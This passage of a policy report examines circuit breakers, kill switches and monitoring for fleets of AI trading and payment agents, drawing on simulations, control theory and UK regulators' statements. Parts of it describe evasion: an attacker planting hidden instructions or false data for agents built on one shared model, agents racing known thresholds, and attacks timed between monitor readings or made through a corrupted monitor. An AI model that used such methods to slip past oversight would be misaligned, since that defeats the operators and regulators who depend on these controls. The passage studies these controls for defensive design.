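The operator can prevent this by capping the flow during the restart, for example with the token bucket described earlier. The time needed to clear the backlog is:

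clearing time = length of pause × normal rate / (cap − normal rate)

With a cap of 100 payments a minute, new payments use half of the capacity and the backlog clears in another 30 minutes. Clearing it takes 75 minutes with a cap of 70 and five hours with a cap of 55. A cap that is too low can therefore cause more delay than the pause did, but one that is too high would let a renewed run through.

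The backlog also needs sorting. Requests that agents made because of a false report should expire, as in the treasury fleet's restart, and a payment due at noon should go ahead of one due on Friday. Sending payments in the order they arrived would put the requests that caused the stop first.

**Agents that return together** can trip the breaker even without an ordinary backlog. If every cooldown ends at 10:30, a thousand agents that each postponed one transfer may all send it then. A cap of 100 transfers a minute and normal business of 50 leave room for 50 postponed transfers a minute, so the operator must spread the returns over at least 20 minutes. Random start times bunch a little by chance, but spreading them over 30 minutes lowers the average to 33 a minute, and few minutes would exceed 50.

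The operator should draw the random waiting times, because an agent trying to protect its owner's money has a reason to ignore a long wait. A random order is also unfair if the bank really is failing, since the companies with early places may get their money out while the rest lose theirs. The operator could instead let every company move a tenth of its balance at a time. This is fairer, as long as the share is based on the balance. If it were based on the amount requested, agents would ask for more than they needed, as investors in gated funds can.

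**Separate trip and reset thresholds**, like those in the treasury fleet's breaker, require a reset threshold that is above normal activity but far enough below the trip threshold that ordinary variation doesn't cross the gap. With an average of 50 payments a minute, a breaker that waits for the count to fall to 20 might never reset. For independent agents, tripping at 78 and resetting at 60 might be far enough apart.

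Operators need more evidence before resetting a breaker when agents are correlated. In the constant-drift example, about two minutes in three fall below the average anyway, so a single quiet minute is weak evidence that a run is over. The operator should average over a longer period and count the payments agents request, because no payments are completed during the stop.

### Exemptions and overrides

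A breaker with too few exemptions blocks payrolls and cash that other firms are waiting for, while one with too many lets the run continue through exempt transactions. The crypto agents' cooldowns exempt "Immediate-action" and "Triggered-action" trades. These are probably the trades most likely to coincide, because one price move or headline could trigger many agents at once. The agent must also check before every trade whether it has permission, so a model that misreads a headline might misjudge the exemption too. The treasury fleet's list of pre-approved payments is safer because it leaves nothing for the agent to interpret.

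An override lets a person reverse a breaker's decision to block or allow an action. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, actions above an agent's ceiling go to a human approver. That works for occasional exceptions, but when a common shock sends a thousand requests at once, the approver either delays them or approves them without proper review. ESMA's draft rules for exchanges are narrower. An exchange may let an order exceed a pre-trade limit only at the member's request, for specific orders, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Exchanges would also have to plan for cases in which staff need to override a circuit breaker's settings by hand.

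It should be easier to stop agents than to restart them, because an employee who stops them by mistake makes some payments late, while one who restarts them by mistake may lose the money for good. Whoever can restart them should not be under pressure to complete the transaction. At Citigroup, the trader who wanted to sell the basket also dismissed the warnings.

### Should agents know the threshold?

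A published threshold helps firms plan and lets regulators check that the operator applied the rule fairly. A treasurer who knows that the breaker trips at £200 million a minute, for example, can schedule a large payment for a quiet time. Publishing the threshold also helps anyone who wants to stay just below it or get out before the breaker trips. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) tests Subrahmanyam's idea that traders bring sales or purchases forward. On days when a share reached its price limit, the study classed 20–40% of the trades before that point, and a larger share of the volume, as suboptimal in this sense.

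Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring system from all agents in their proposed market, and Reid and colleagues would hide the trigger. Agents can test for a fixed secret threshold, but one that changes at random is harder to learn. Suppose the operator draws a new threshold each morning, with every value between £150 million and £250 million equally likely. If the flow reaches £190 million without tripping the breaker, the next £10 million has a one-in-six chance of tripping it. With a known threshold of £200 million, the same £10 million would certainly trip it, so an agent has a stronger reason to hurry.

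However, agents might start to hurry at £150 million instead. A random threshold is also harder to defend to a customer whose payment stopped at £160 million on Tuesday, after £240 million went through on Monday. The operator could seal each day's threshold in advance and give it to the regulator afterwards, which would at least prove that nobody chose it to hurt a particular customer.

EU rule-makers have also debated how much exchanges should disclose about their circuit breakers. ESMA's *SMSG advice on MiFID MiFIR third consultation package* (2024), from the regulator's stakeholder group, objected that an earlier draft would have barred exchanges from disclosing their circuit-breaker parameters, although the revised MiFID II requires them to publish trigger conditions. Other respondents warned that very detailed data on past trips could help manipulators. The 2025 draft would require exchanges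 to publish the reference price, the minimum length of a halt and the limits of any price collar. It drops a plan to publish yearly data on trips and would let exchanges keep secret how many orders per second a member may send.

The operator of an agent breaker could likewise publish what the breaker measures, what happens after a trip and how long the pause lasts, but keep the exact threshold private. Customers mostly need to know when their payments will resume, and the threshold is most useful to someone trying to get around the breaker.

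### Tripping a breaker on purpose

Some people and firms gain from a halt. A trader who has bet against a bank's shares might want its customers' money frozen. A company that owes money at noon might welcome an excuse to pay late. The bank itself may gain because a halt keeps cash in its accounts, which gives it a reason to set the threshold low if it controls its own breaker.

A poorly chosen trigger lets an attacker trip the breaker cheaply. If the threshold is 78 payments a minute and the average is 50, an attacker needs only 28 extra payments in a minute, which could be for £1 each. A threshold in pounds costs more to reach, unless the breaker counts requests without checking whether the account can cover them. One agent could then freeze all the others by requesting a £200 million transfer from an empty account.

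The operator has several replies:

- **Count only requests that the account can cover.** The attacker then needs real money, although the same money can be used again if the breaker counts transfers that return to the account.
- **Cap each owner's contribution.** If no owner can add more than £1 million to the count, reaching £200 million takes 200 owners. The weakness is that a single large company with a faulty agent no longer trips the breaker, so that agent needs its own limit.
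- **Tie agents to owners.** Without this, one attacker can pose as 200 owners. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking each agent's identity to a verified legal owner, and making agents post a bond that they forfeit for malicious behaviour.
- **Make the first response mild.** If the first threshold only slows payments, a deliberate trip gains the attacker a short delay instead of a freeze.

These replies don't work if the attacker tricks other people's agents. Nagaraj and Lee describe an attacker who plants a hidden instruction or false market data that all agents on one model read, and times it for a moment of stress, when the agents have most at stake and human reviewers are busiest. They focus on the harm from the agents' joint action and do not estimate how likely or costly it would be. But an attacker could use the same method to force a halt, because each request would come from a genuine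 owner with real money and the breaker would correctly trip.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that running more agents on the same model would make the attack more rewarding. They recommend using different models, separating groups of agents, or blocking the catastrophic action. When a breaker halts the agents, the operator can also reduce the attacker's gain by exempting essential payments and reviewing every trip quickly. If staff find the false data within five minutes and can end the pause early, the attacker gains much less than from a fixed one-hour pause.

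### Which settings carry over to agents?

The table compares four existing controls with the invented treasury fleet's breaker. Each column describes one example, because settings vary between countries and products.

| Setting | Exchange halt (US, whole market) | Firm kill switch (EU rules) | Payment hold (UK, suspected fraud) | Software breaker (HiveMind) | Agent breaker (treasury fleet, invented) |
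|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger quantity | Fall in the S&P 500 | Staff judgement, often after an alert | Reasonable suspicion of fraud | Failed requests | Money that agents ask to move |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% or 20% | The firm decides | The bank decides | Half of requests fail | £200 million |
| Window | Since the previous close | None fixed | None fixed | Last 20 requests | One minute |
| Scope | All US shares and share options | One algorithm, trader or client, or the whole firm | One payment | One service | All the fleet's transfers out of one bank |
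| Delay | Seconds | Immediate once someone acts | None, as the payment has not left | None after the trip | Two seconds |
| Length | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Until staff restart | Up to 72 extra hours | Ten seconds | 30 minutes |
| Restart | An auction in each share | By hand | The bank finishes its checks | One test request | Test group, then random groups |
| Exemptions | First two levels do not apply after 3:25 p.m. | Completed trades stand | Payments without suspicion | None | Payroll approved in advance |
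| Override | None for traders | Authorised staff | The bank | None for the calling program | Two people |

The structure of these controls transfers to AI agents better than the specific numbers do. A breaker for agents needs a baseline of normal activity, a gap between tripping and resetting, a restart in steps, and a stop that the agents cannot undo. The kill switch can also stop a single algorithm, which is worth copying because a fault in one model version need not stop every agent.

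Several settings need changing before these breakers can be used on groups of agents. A software breaker has to test recovery with a sample of agents instead of a single request. The length of an exchange halt has to suit the people who investigate, not the agents. The UK hold relies on case-by-case judgement, which works for one suspicious payment but would fail with a thousand at once.

Exchange breakers trip on price falls and software breakers trip on a count of failures, but neither trigger transfers to a run on deposits. Any threshold that assumes independent agents is also unsafe, because false trips jump from one a week to 30 or 300 a day when the agents are not independent.

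An operator could find a starting threshold by running the breaker silently for several months, recording each time it would have tripped but not stopping anything. Staff would then check what the agents were doing at those times. ESMA's draft would similarly require exchanges to take account of how often their breakers tripped in earlier years, review their method at least annually and be able to justify their thresholds. A fleet that doubles in size within a year would need more frequent reviews. Silent running measures false trips well, but it provides little evidence about missed ones unless a real run occurs during the trial.

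## What do models and simulations say about how well these controls would work?

Silent running cannot show whether a breaker would stop a real run, and nobody can deliberately start one to find out, so researchers simulate runs or work out mathematically what a breaker could achieve. Two works from 2026 do this at length, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Kohli simulates a market of AI investment advisers and finds that three cheap changes, one of them a breaker, remove nearly two-thirds of the agents' worst effects on prices. Nagaraj and Lee prove, under one strong assumption, that no monitoring or intervention lowers the chance of an irreversible disaster.

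### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli's agents invest their clients' savings in 20 US shares. The simulation creates baseline prices, for a market without agents, by joining stretches of real returns from 1990 to 2022. The stretches average about 20 trading days, which keeps calm and turbulent periods intact. The agents' trades push prices away from this baseline. The market absorbs about 5% of their outstanding buying or selling each day, so the effect gradually fades.

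On each simulated day, every agent goes through three steps:

1. It forecasts each share's return. If the client consults it that day, it adjusts the portfolio to fit the forecast. The chance of a consultation is 10% after a flat day and 55% after a market move three times the usual size.
2. It checks the portfolio's risk. Half of the agents aim for a fixed level of volatility, so they halve their shares if measured volatility reaches twice the target. Three in ten halve their shares when the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
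3. It makes the whole adjustment the same day.

The simulation models the US market-wide halt by preventing agents from pushing the index any lower for the rest of the day once it is down 7%. The halt rarely had any effect. It began to restrict trading in a harsh version where every agent followed risk rules, prices moved in proportion to sales and agents held 20% of the market, but on only 0.32% of days, or less than one day a year. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about exchange halts, because most of the damage it measures happens well before the index has fallen 7%.

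The simulation also includes the prices that would have occurred without agents, so Kohli can isolate the agents' effect. The loss measure is again the five-day fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of periods. When agents held 5% of the market, this measure was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, so chance alone can shift it substantially. Kohli therefore tests each remedy on the same price paths, clients and opinions as the unprotected market.

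One comparison comes close to testing a staggered cooldown. Kohli gave the same opinions to always-on agents and to an older kind of automated adviser, which reviews each client's portfolio only once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. The worst falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the always-on agents, so the slower design reduced them by about a third to almost half. But the margin of error is wide. When agents held 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79, so the true difference could be small. The older adviser also ignores small imbalances in a portfolio, so the delay was not the only difference between the two designs.

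### Which remedies worked?

The table shows the main remedies when agents hold 5% of the market. The last column is the change in clients' risk-adjusted yearly return.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls | Change in clients' return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten model providers | +0.2% (± 5) | +0.03 |
| Make forecasts much more personal to each client | +6% (± 3) | +0.41 |
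| Add a large random error to each agent's forecasts | +12% (± 4) | −2.26 |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (± 6) | +0.40 |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% (± 6) | −0.02 |
| Breaker on the agents' combined trading, 20% threshold | −35% (± 4) | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% (± 4) | +0.36 |

The first three remedies try to make the agents' opinions differ, and none reduced the worst falls. Opinions in this model mostly move money from one share to another. Adding random errors also made the agents trade more, and clients paid for it. At the largest setting, the agents replaced their whole portfolios about 11 times a year.

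The remedies that worked spread out the agents' automatic selling. If every agent sells half of its client's shares at a loss of 15%, a falling market triggers sales for clients with similar portfolios at about the same time. If the thresholds range from 10% to 20% instead, each client still has a loss limit, but the same fall triggers the sales one after another, which gives buyers time to arrive between them.

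The better remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut them by 19%. When every agent followed the loss rule instead, spreading trades cut them by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the reverse, that spreading trades would work better for the volatility target and varying the settings for the loss rule. The proposed explanation is that agents with a volatility target react to the same turbulent market however slowly each of them trades, so only different settings keep them from acting together. The loss rule produces sudden large sales, which do less damage when agents spread them out. Varying the settings may add little under this rule because clients with different portfolios already reach the loss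 limit at different times.

When Kohli tested 14 variations of the assumptions, such as thinner trading or larger price effects, the reduction stayed between 59% and 70%, fairly close to the original 63%. The effect on clients' returns varied more, from a loss of 1.03 percentage points a year to a gain of 2.73. None of these effects differed clearly from zero, so "no measurable cost" is a fair description, but a modest cost could have gone undetected.

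The combined remedies also helped against shocks that originated outside the agents' rules. False pessimism that reached every model provider lowered the market by about 1.2% without the remedies and by 0.64% with them. In a replay of 2020, the remedies reduced the extra fall that agents caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, although the uncertainty range for the 2.5 figure is roughly zero to five.

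A further test produced the runaway cascade that did not occur in the main simulation. Kohli let buyers withdraw during a crisis, so that each sale moved prices up to three times as far as usual. The agents' effect on prices then grew without limit in one of the three unprotected markets, while none of the three protected markets collapsed. Three runs are too few to show how often this would happen, but they suggest that the result depends heavily on how many buyers stay.

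### How much of that does the breaker do?

Kohli's breaker is closer to a rate limit that switches on under stress than to a halt. Shares in the model change hands about once a year, so a normal day's volume is about 0.4% of the market. Agents that together hold 5% of the market trip a 20% threshold when their net trading reaches about 1.6% of their holdings in a day. The breaker then limits them to half that rate. If every agent with the loss rule tried to halve its shares on the same day, the sales would equal 15% of all the agents' holdings and take about 19 trading days, so some clients would wait almost four weeks for the protection they had chosen.

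This breaker restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7%, or about nine days in five years, when combined with the other two remedies, because the agents then rarely sold together. When the agents acted on stronger opinions, the breaker restricted trading on 14.5% of days even with the other remedies in place.

It is unclear whether the breaker added anything to the 63% reduction. Spreading trades left 76% of the worst falls and varying the rules left 48%. If those effects multiply, the two remedies together would leave about 36%, a 64% reduction without a breaker, but Kohli did not test that pair alone. The breaker might still matter, since nine days in five years could include the worst ones, but the 63% reduction is much better evidence for varying the rules and spreading trades than for circuit breakers.

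The test also makes the breaker look more effective than it would be, because the agents' rules never make them sell early to get ahead of it. This rules out the magnet effect that Chen and colleagues model for exchange halts. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who foresee the agents' sales. These traders could soften the fall by buying what the agents sell, or deepen it by selling first.

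Kohli, an independent researcher, wrote the preprint alone and assumed what share of the market agents hold. The 20 stocks are all in large US companies and are easier to sell than most bonds or loans. Kohli has published the code and every raw result, so others can check the calculations and change the assumptions.

### Running a breaker without seeing anyone's trades

A breaker on combined trading needs a total that no single firm has, and firms will not hand over their clients' trades. Kohli points out that the breaker needs only a sum, and cryptographers have ways to add numbers without revealing them. In one common method, the firms agree on random numbers that cancel out:

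| Firm | Net sales by its clients | Random number | What the firm reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 million | +£400 million | £430 million |
| B | £50 million | −£150 million | −£100 million |
| C | −£10 million (net buying) | −£250 million | −£260 million |
| Total | £70 million | £0 | £70 million |

Each report is meaningless alone, but the reports add up to the correct total. The protocol then adds a small random error so nobody can detect one client's trades by comparing totals. The error needed to hide one client doesn't depend on the number of clients, so it matters less as that number grows.

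In one set of runs, a breaker that used the exact total reduced the worst falls by 41%. The private version matched that with ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting it reduced them by only 24%, and the random error caused many of the false trips described earlier.

Kohli assumes that every firm follows the protocol correctly. A firm that under-reported its clients' selling could keep the breaker from tripping, and the secrecy that protects clients would make the false report hard to find. The simulated breaker also works from one total a day, while the treasury fleet would need a new total every second or so.

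#### A warning index from the same totals

The same sums could warn a supervisor before a crisis. Kohli's fragility index is

index = *Y* × σ × √*s* / (1 − *k*)

where *s* is the typical size of the agents' daily net trading as a share of normal volume, σ is the market's daily volatility, *Y* measures how far trades move prices, and *k* is the loop gain. If *Y* is 1, volatility is 1.2%, *s* is 4% and the loop gain is close to zero, the index is 0.24%. If the agents' net trading becomes four times as large, the index doubles. If market volatility then doubles as well, the index doubles again.

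Kohli tested the index on 240 generated markets with widely varying settings, using its value in the first half of each market's history to forecast the worst falls in the second half. Kohli fitted the forecasting formula to 160 of the markets. In the other 80, the index explained 56% of the variation in the logarithms of the worst falls, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and the concentration of model providers explained none.

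A supervisor could use the index to notice that risk had risen, but not to predict a loss precisely. Its average error was 0.39 percentage points, while the median fall was 0.87%. Leaving out the loop gain, *k*, did not make the forecasts worse, because *k* was small in most of these markets. It would matter most when close to 1, but the simulations provide little data there. All 240 markets came from the simulator that inspired the formula, so the test does not show how the index would perform on real trading.

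### Crashes that last minutes

Kohli's model moves one trading day at a time, so it cannot reproduce a crash that begins and ends within minutes. Wang and Saxena simulated such a crash using hundreds of agents that copy the recorded decisions of language models. None of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered the trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies.

The exchange rule allows 15 seconds for buyers to return before trading pauses, so that brief disturbances don't trigger a pause. This delay may explain the result, because all the agents' orders in the simulation arrive within one decision cycle and the burst could be over before a pause is due.

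Two controls on the agents themselves did work. One automatically freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other is a hard loss limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena report that these removed both the crash caused by the fake headline and the extra fall caused by agents that sell when prices drop. The result held in 15 variations of the simulation. As with Kohli's breaker, though, success in a simulated market for one stock doesn't show how agents would behave once they had learned where the limits were.

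### How fast must a monitor be?

In Chapter 4 of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee work out how fast a monitor has to be. They treat a breaker as a problem of control under partial observation. The controller cannot directly observe that an agent has gone wrong, so it has to decide when to act from imperfect readings taken at intervals.

Suppose that an attacker has tampered with a trading agent, which starts borrowing more and more towards a fixed limit. The breaker must detect the change and act before the agent reaches the limit:

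detection time + reaction time < distance to the limit / speed towards it

If *d* is the time between readings, the average detection time is

detection time = *d* × [½ + ln(1/*a*) / *I*]

Here *a* is the tolerance for false alarms (a smaller value means fewer of them), and *I* measures how much information one reading provides. The ½ reflects that trouble starts, on average, halfway between two readings.

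In Nagaraj and Lee's example, *a* is 0.001 and *I* is 0.2, so the monitor needs about 35 readings to reach the required confidence. At ten readings a second, detection takes 3.5 seconds, so the breaker acts well before the agent would reach its limit at 20 seconds. At one reading every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

Even one reading a second would be too slow, because detection would take 35 seconds and the agent would reach the limit in 20. With these values, the readings have to be no more than about 0.57 seconds apart. Lowering *a* to one in a million to reduce false alarms would roughly double the detection time, so the readings would have to be even closer together.

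A cascade accelerates, so it leaves less time than this example suggests. If the agent's speed doubled every five seconds, it would reach the limit in under ten seconds instead of 20. The readings would then need to be about 0.27 seconds apart if each were only as informative as before. Faster movement would probably make each reading more informative, which would allow longer gaps.

#### What more monitors can and cannot add

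More monitors help only if their errors differ. For example, five programs that read the same payment log will all miss a false entry in it. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, five monitors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two. The same arithmetic limits Kohli's effective number of decision-makers.

Monitors cannot detect problems that do not change what they measure. Suppose a company's monitors track the number and value of its payments but not who receives them. If an attacker redirects the usual supplier payments to a new account, neither figure changes, so adding more monitors of the same kind will not reveal the attack. The company needs a monitor that checks the recipients.

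Nagaraj and Lee also give a formal reason to count what agents request, as the treasury fleet's breaker does. When a breaker works, it keeps completed payments looking normal, so nobody can tell from those payments whether the agents are still trying to leave.

Their timing results are useful for anyone who runs several monitors. If ten monitors each take a reading every ten seconds at the same moment, the system goes unchecked for ten seconds at a time. Spacing the readings evenly cuts the gap to one second, but an attacker who learns the schedule can act between readings. Adding a random shift to each reading keeps the gap below two seconds and makes it harder to exploit. The average time to detect a lasting problem is about the same in all three cases.

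An attacker might also control one of the monitors. Averaging the monitors' readings is then unsafe, because one false reading can shift the average by any amount. Using the median prevents this until half the monitors are corrupt, but it takes about 57% more readings to reach the same confidence, so detection in the trading example would take about 5.5 seconds instead of 3.5.

### The disaster that no breaker can stop

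Speed is no help against an act that is complete as soon as it begins. Suppose a company's agent may send instant payments from an account that holds £5 million. About once in every 1,000 working days, it misreads an invoice and sends the whole balance to a fraudster. The chance that this happens at least once in *T* days is

chance = 1 − e^(−λ*T*)

where λ (lambda) is the daily rate, here 0.001. Over a year of 250 working days the chance is 22%. A monitor that sees the payment when the bank sends it is already too late. A second monitor, a quicker alarm or a more powerful kill switch would leave the figure at 22%.

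Nagaraj and Lee state as a general result that every policy that acts while the agents are running leaves the chance of an irreversible disaster unchanged, regardless of how many monitors it uses, what triggers it or when it acts. Only a change made beforehand can lower that chance. For example, if the bank refuses any payment by the agent above £50,000, the agent cannot lose £5 million in one payment.

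Nagaraj and Lee get this result by assuming that the disastrous act takes no time and that its likelihood depends only on what the agent is able to do. In their model, nothing a monitor or breaker does while the agent is running can change that likelihood. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, as they openly say. Their simulation cannot test the result, because it draws the time of each disaster without regard to the controls, so the controls could not have made a difference.

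The assumption fits the misread invoice, which gives no warning, but it fits an attack less well. If someone tampers with an agent at 10:00 and the agent sends the money at 10:20, a monitor that detects odd behaviour at 10:10 can disconnect the agent in time. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt counts only if it comes before the act, and that the controller learns of the act only when it happens. However, the controller can sometimes detect warning signs before the act.

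A bank run is also a series of irreversible payments, but the theorem concerns the chance that at least one irreversible event happens, and the number of them often matters more to a bank. In the opening example, nothing could recall the first transfers, but the breaker still kept £4.8 billion in the bank.

Nagaraj and Lee make an exception for actions where some time must pass between the request and the moment it becomes final, because a breaker can act in between. The action becomes more controllable as that interval grows beyond the time needed to detect and react. They class a compulsory delay as prevention because someone has to build it into the payment system before the agents start. By that definition, several controls in this field are preventive even though they operate while agents are running.

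| Control | The first bad payment | Later bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker that trips on completed payments | Leaves the account | The breaker stops them after it trips |
| Compulsory delay, with a breaker on the waiting payments | The breaker may stop it | The breaker may stop them |
| Cap of £50,000 on each payment | Loses at most £50,000 | Add up until another control stops them |
| No permission to make payments | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

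The numbers in Chapter 4 are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call their two- or three-dimensional picture of an agent a deliberate caricature. Nobody has measured how much an operator can learn about a real agent from a reading, or how often a real agent makes a disastrous payment. The formulas are most useful for finding which quantity a design leaves out. For example, an operator who cannot estimate how quickly its agents could reach a limit has no basis for choosing how often to check them.

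### What prevention costs

Limits set in advance can also block harmless activity. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade in a simulated market with and without checks on their orders. In one task, the model acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time. The only misconduct the researchers' rules detected in this task was a model trading with itself, when a new order matched one of its own earlier quotes.

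Without the checks, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. With them, it never did, because they rejected any such order. The checks also reduced its completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of that reduction came from an unnecessary secondary rule that limited how many different prices the model could quote on one side. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke this rule, 16 would have traded with the model's own quotes, and only nine broke the cap on its total open orders. An operator who saw only that the checks worked might never discover the effect of the price limit.

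A written reminder about conduct was a poor substitute. It reduced the number of sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from ten to two. Haiku had rarely traded with itself, and the reminder cut its overall trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

Nandi and colleagues tested one account at a time, so their experiment does not show what happens when every market maker faces the same checks. If all of them quoted less, each sale by other agents would probably move prices further. That would raise the loop gain and make a cascade slightly more likely. A firm could not see this effect by testing its own agent.

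### Where the two works disagree

Kohli's findings on circuit breakers are compatible with Nagaraj and Lee's view. The price falls in Kohli's simulation fade as buyers return, and Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can be decisive against reversible harm. Two of Kohli's three successful remedies, varied rules and slower trading, are in place before trouble starts, so Nagaraj and Lee could count them as structural.

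Whether a sale counts as reversible depends on the measure. Suppose an agent sells a client's shares during a dip, and the market recovers a week later. Kohli's main measure would treat the damage as a temporary fall in prices. Nagaraj and Lee list a completed trade among their irreversible events, because the client cannot undo the sale at the low price. A breaker that calms the market quickly may therefore do nothing for the clients whose agents sold first.

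The studies do conflict over shared AI models. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing the systemic risk requires limiting dependence on any single model. Kohli replies that spreading clients over more providers left market-wide selling unchanged, and that rules should target synchronised automation instead. They disagree partly because they focus on different kinds of shock. Nagaraj and Lee are most concerned about a single provider being corrupted, and when Kohli tested that case, spreading clients over ten providers did reduce the damage.

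The rest comes from how Kohli built the agents. Fixed code determines when they cut risk, and it is the same whichever language model a client uses. The model's output only shifts a portfolio slightly away from its standard mix, so changing the provider could hardly have affected market-wide selling. In Wang and Saxena's tests, by contrast, the language models set how much to sell, and all three sold everything after one headline.

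Which result applies to a real firm therefore depends on how much its agents may do based on an opinion. The firm can set this with a limit outside the model. If an agent may sell no more than 5% of a portfolio in a day because of news, 400 agents that believe the same false headline would sell a twentieth of what they sold in Wang and Saxena's crash, and people would have until the next day to correct the mistake.

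## Who could stop agents that belong to many firms?

A limit of 5% a day protects a market only if most firms adopt it, and no rule requires them to. Suppose few have, and the false report about the bank appears again. This time the thousand companies' agents move their deposits and also sell the bank's shares in London, its bonds through dealers in Frankfurt and its US-listed shares through brokers in New York. Each company can stop its own agent, each exchange can halt its own market, and the bank can hold a few suspicious payments, but nobody can stop all the transfers and sales.

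Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by how much governance they share. A company that runs all the agents in a system can halt them all. On a shared platform such as an exchange, the agents belong to different firms that have accepted one rulebook. In an open environment, no central authority covers everyone, and agents can fail together in ways "that no single organisation's controls can reach". The run on the bank spans markets with different rulebooks, so it is closest to the open environment, even though each market has an operator.

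### What each institution can see and stop

| Institution | What it can see | What it can stop | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Orders on its own market, and which member sent them | One member, one security or the whole market | Its rulebook, under securities law |
| Payment operator | The size and time of payments between banks | One bank's access, or the whole system | Scheme rules. The Bank of England can also direct the operators of the main UK systems |
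| Securities regulator | Detailed trading records, mostly the next day | One firm, one security or a whole market | Statute, including emergency powers |
| Cloud provider | Computing load and network traffic | A customer's servers | Its contract |
| Model provider | Requests to its own models | An account, a model version or a function | Its contract |

An exchange can act quickly against one firm. On 19 February 2024 the Chinese fund manager Lingjun sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares (about $360 million) within a minute of the market opening. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges then barred its accounts from trading for three days. If a thousand firms had each sold 2.57 million yuan of shares, prices might have moved as far, but no account would have stood out.

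A payment operator could stop the agents' payments more completely, but only by stopping everyone else's too. On 20 October 2014 a technical fault shut CHAPS, the UK's large-payment system, for most of the working day and held up house purchases across the country. The Bank of England kept the system open into the evening to clear the backlog. A halt of a few hours is therefore survivable, at least when the operator also extends the deadlines.

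Regulators have wider powers, but they use them more slowly. The SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days, or in all US shares for up to 90 days unless the President disapproves. It can also restrict a particular activity in an emergency, as it did in September 2008 when it banned short selling, or betting on a fall in price, in about 800 financial companies. The same power might cover an order restricting sales by AI agents, although nobody has tested that. In January 1980 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, stopped trading in grain contracts for two days after President Carter restricted sales to the Soviet Union. The CFTC had a weekend to decide because Carter announced the embargo on a Friday evening.

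Deposits fall under separate law. Once EU authorities judge that a bank is failing or likely to fail, they can suspend its payments until the end of the next business day and let depositors withdraw a daily amount in the meantime. This is very close to a circuit breaker for a bank run. But a sound bank facing a false report would not qualify until the run had made it likely to fail.

All of these emergency powers need officials to meet, agree and publish an order, while the invented run could empty the accounts within a minute. The US market-wide breaker is fast because the exchanges and the SEC settled the rule in advance.

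### What authorities have said

UK officials have discussed a market-wide stop for AI more openly than most. According to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Commons, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. The procedure he described suits a risk that builds over months, because the Bank would tend to speak first to the firms and then to regulators if it became concerned.

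In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the FCA exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disputed the description in April and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations. In its formal reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank said that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could rise rapidly.

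Sarah Breeden went further in her speech of 30 June, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Reuters presented this as a potential shift after years in which officials had insisted that existing rules were enough. Breeden was tentative about market-wide stops, saying that the Bank's simulation work with the BIS and the Bundesbank "can also explore" whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches. These measures are a research question, with no threshold, operator or timetable.

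Her wording also describes a control too narrow for the hypothetical bank run. It covers trading, so deposits would fall outside it, and it refers to a meltdown caused by "faulty AI models", whereas in the bank run every agent does what its owner wants. A breaker that tripped only on evidence of a fault would therefore act too late or not at all. Business Quarter reports that by November the FPC had acknowledged that harm could arise even when each system worked as intended.

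Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' own goals. A firm might, for instance, instruct its trading agent to sell more slowly when the market is falling fast. A firm that did this alone would sell after its competitors and at a worse price, so firms would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to all of them.

Officials have sent mixed signals since then. Breeden discussed the balance between innovation and stability in a September interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026). On 30 September, Popowicz reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a kill switch before regulation arrived (*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). According to Legal 500, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told the Treasury Committee two weeks later that the regulator was not asking for new AI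 powers yet and would first make full use of its existing ones.

That same week Breeden called AI a "systemic risk", though mainly because of cyberattacks (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches*, 2026). Hall's tone had changed too, and he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

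The most recent official position is in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November. It says recent incidents show how agents, alone or together, can depart from their developers' and users' aims. Its section on frontier AI calls for access controls, monitoring, rigorous testing and better recovery plans, and says interventions should be proportionate. It does not propose a market-wide stop.

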